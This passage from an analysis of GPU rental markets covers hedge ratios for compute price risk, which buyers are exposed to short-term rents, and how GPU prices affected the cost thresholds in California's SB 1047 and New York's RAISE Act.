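Suppose the laboratory's price has a volatility of 30%, the index has a volatility of 40%, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The best hedge ratio is 0.8 × 30 ÷ 40 = 0.6. The remaining risk is √(1 − correlation²) of the original, which also happens to be 0.6, so the volatility falls from 30% to 18%.

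| Correlation | Best hedge ratio | Risk remaining | Risk remaining if the laboratory hedges everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.71 | 31% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 87% | 120% |

With a correlation of 0.5, a laboratory that hedges all its GPU-hours ends up with more risk than if it had done nothing. (The ratio applies to the value of the rental. If the laboratory pays more per hour than the index price, it needs proportionally more contracts.)

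In the training example, a ratio of 0.6 means hedging 1.31 million GPU-hours, or 1,800 of CME's planned contracts. If the hedge leaves 60% of the risk, the reserve needed to keep the chance of overspending at one in ten falls from $2.1 million to about $1.2 million. If futures cost 5% more than the expected rent, the laboratory pays about $170,000 on average to free up $900,000. A group that would otherwise cancel an experiment to build the reserve could find this worthwhile, but a company with plenty of cash might not.

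Nobody can estimate the correlation well yet, and the early evidence is discouraging. Smalera (2026), in *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI’s exposure may be different*, cites SemiAnalysis data in which one-year contract prices rose about 38% over six months while listed spot prices fell about 28%. SemiAnalysis's composite index fell only about 1% between October and March. On either figure, an index of posted prices would have been a poor hedge for a one-year contract. It should be a better hedge for a laboratory that rents by the hour from the neoclouds in the index.

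The available markets are also too small. Even this partial hedge would take 1.31 million event contracts, about two and a half times the number traders held across all of Kalshi's GPU markets at the end of July. Exchange futures had not started trading by early December. A private deal like Hyperbolic's option in November would be about the right size, but the laboratory would need someone willing to bear the risk that rents rise rather than fall. For most renters, a fixed-price rental contract is still the practical hedge.

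### Who is exposed to short-term prices

The largest buyers have fixed much of their supply for years ahead. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, though some amounts are upper limits. Company announcements confirm several of OpenAI's contracts. OpenAI committed $38 billion to Amazon's cloud over seven years and agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft's. In February 2026, Amazon announced that OpenAI would also use 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, which no GPU price index covers. Other reports describe the largest contract, about $300 billion with Oracle.

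Smalera argues that Kalshi's forward curves therefore price the wrong companies. OpenAI and its peers pay under take-or-pay contracts, which oblige them to pay for a set quantity whether they use it or not, so a jump in the hourly rent hardly touches them. Their risk is that demand falls short, or that better chips make their fixed price look high. (Smalera works for Augment, a brokerage that holds or whose affiliates hold a stake in Anthropic.)

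The argument is right about most of the money but goes too far. Anthropic's third quarter shows that a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in long contracts can still be exposed to short-term prices, because capacity that arrives in 2029 doesn't help with a surge in 2026. Only $70.7 billion of its $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations falls due in the year after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

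Smalera's example of an exposed company is also doubtful. Reflection AI, a start-up founded in 2024, has agreed to buy more than $1 billion of compute from the neocloud Nebius through 2029, after raising about $2.6 billion in total. If the contract price is fixed, as is usual, Reflection has the same protection as OpenAI but much less money to meet its obligations.

Smaller buyers depend most on short-term prices. They include start-ups without the credit or the deposit for a long contract, academics whose grants cover one project at a time, and nonprofit groups that study AI safety. With a $500,000 grant, such a group can rent 250,000 GPU-hours at $2.00 but only 169,000 at $2.95, so the higher price cuts its experiments by about a third. It may also have to compete for the same GPUs as a large laboratory that needs extra capacity. Its advantage is that small jobs can move, so a group that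 needs eight GPUs can rent whichever ones are cheap that week. Kong and colleagues calculate that transferring a partly trained model with 7 billion parameters between machines takes under a second on a fast link and about 19 minutes over an ordinary internet connection.

There is little public evidence that any of these buyers, or the lenders and funders behind them, use price indexes or forward curves to set budgets. Most accounts of how they might come from people with something to sell. Kutler quotes Silicon Data's Carmen Li as saying that a company's technology and finance chiefs can now look at the same chart to decide whether to build, buy or hedge. Silicon Data says it has more than 500 clients, but a client may want the data for trading, research or negotiation. Lenders have used simpler rules. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave's lenders agreed to write down the value of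 its GPUs to zero in equal steps over six years, a schedule that doesn't change when rents do.

A funder could use a price index without trading. It could award a grant in GPU-hours, or promise to increase the grant if a named index rises above a set level. The funder would then carry the price risk for many small groups, and it can more easily hold a reserve than any of them.

### Laws that depend on the cost of training

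GPU prices can also determine which AI models a law covers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, even if they owned their chips.

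The earlier token example assumed that an H100 performs 1.5 billion billion useful operations an hour. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 67 million H100-hours. A training run that exceeds 10^26 operations therefore also costs more than $100 million, as long as an H100 rents for more than $1.50 an hour. Below that price, a developer could exceed 10^26 operations and still spend less than $100 million. The October 2025 low for one-year contracts was $1.70 an hour, just above that price.

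On B200s, the same training run takes about 27 million GPU-hours if the chip is 2.5 times as fast, so it reaches SB 1047's $100 million threshold at $3.75 per GPU-hour. On Ornn's index, the B200 rented for $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 and $4.95 in late April. At those prices, the run would have cost $62 million if it began in March and $132 million if it began in April, so SB 1047, had it been in force, would have covered only the April run.

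A developer would also have had some choice of price, because the bill asked for a reasonable assessment of the market average and published H100 prices in 2026 differed by a factor of almost eight. Over time, the dollar test would have exempted larger training runs as chips improved. With computation per dollar rising 49% a year, $100 million buys 3.3 times as much training after three years. Supporters of a cost test could reasonably welcome this, because it keeps the law aimed at developers with large budgets. But if the danger comes from what a model can do, the test would exempt increasingly dangerous models.

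New York's RAISE Act began with similar tests. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. It also covered models made by distillation, or training on the output of such a model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Its duties applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. The three-month run on 1,000 H100s costs close to $5 million, so if it were a distillation run, it would be covered at $2.50 per GPU-hour but exempt below $2.28.

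After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the final text dropped the cost tests. It defines a frontier model by the 10^26 operations alone and places the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, much as California's later law, SB 53, does. A change in GPU rents no longer affects whether a given model counts as a frontier model, although cheaper computing will still lead to more models that reach the threshold.
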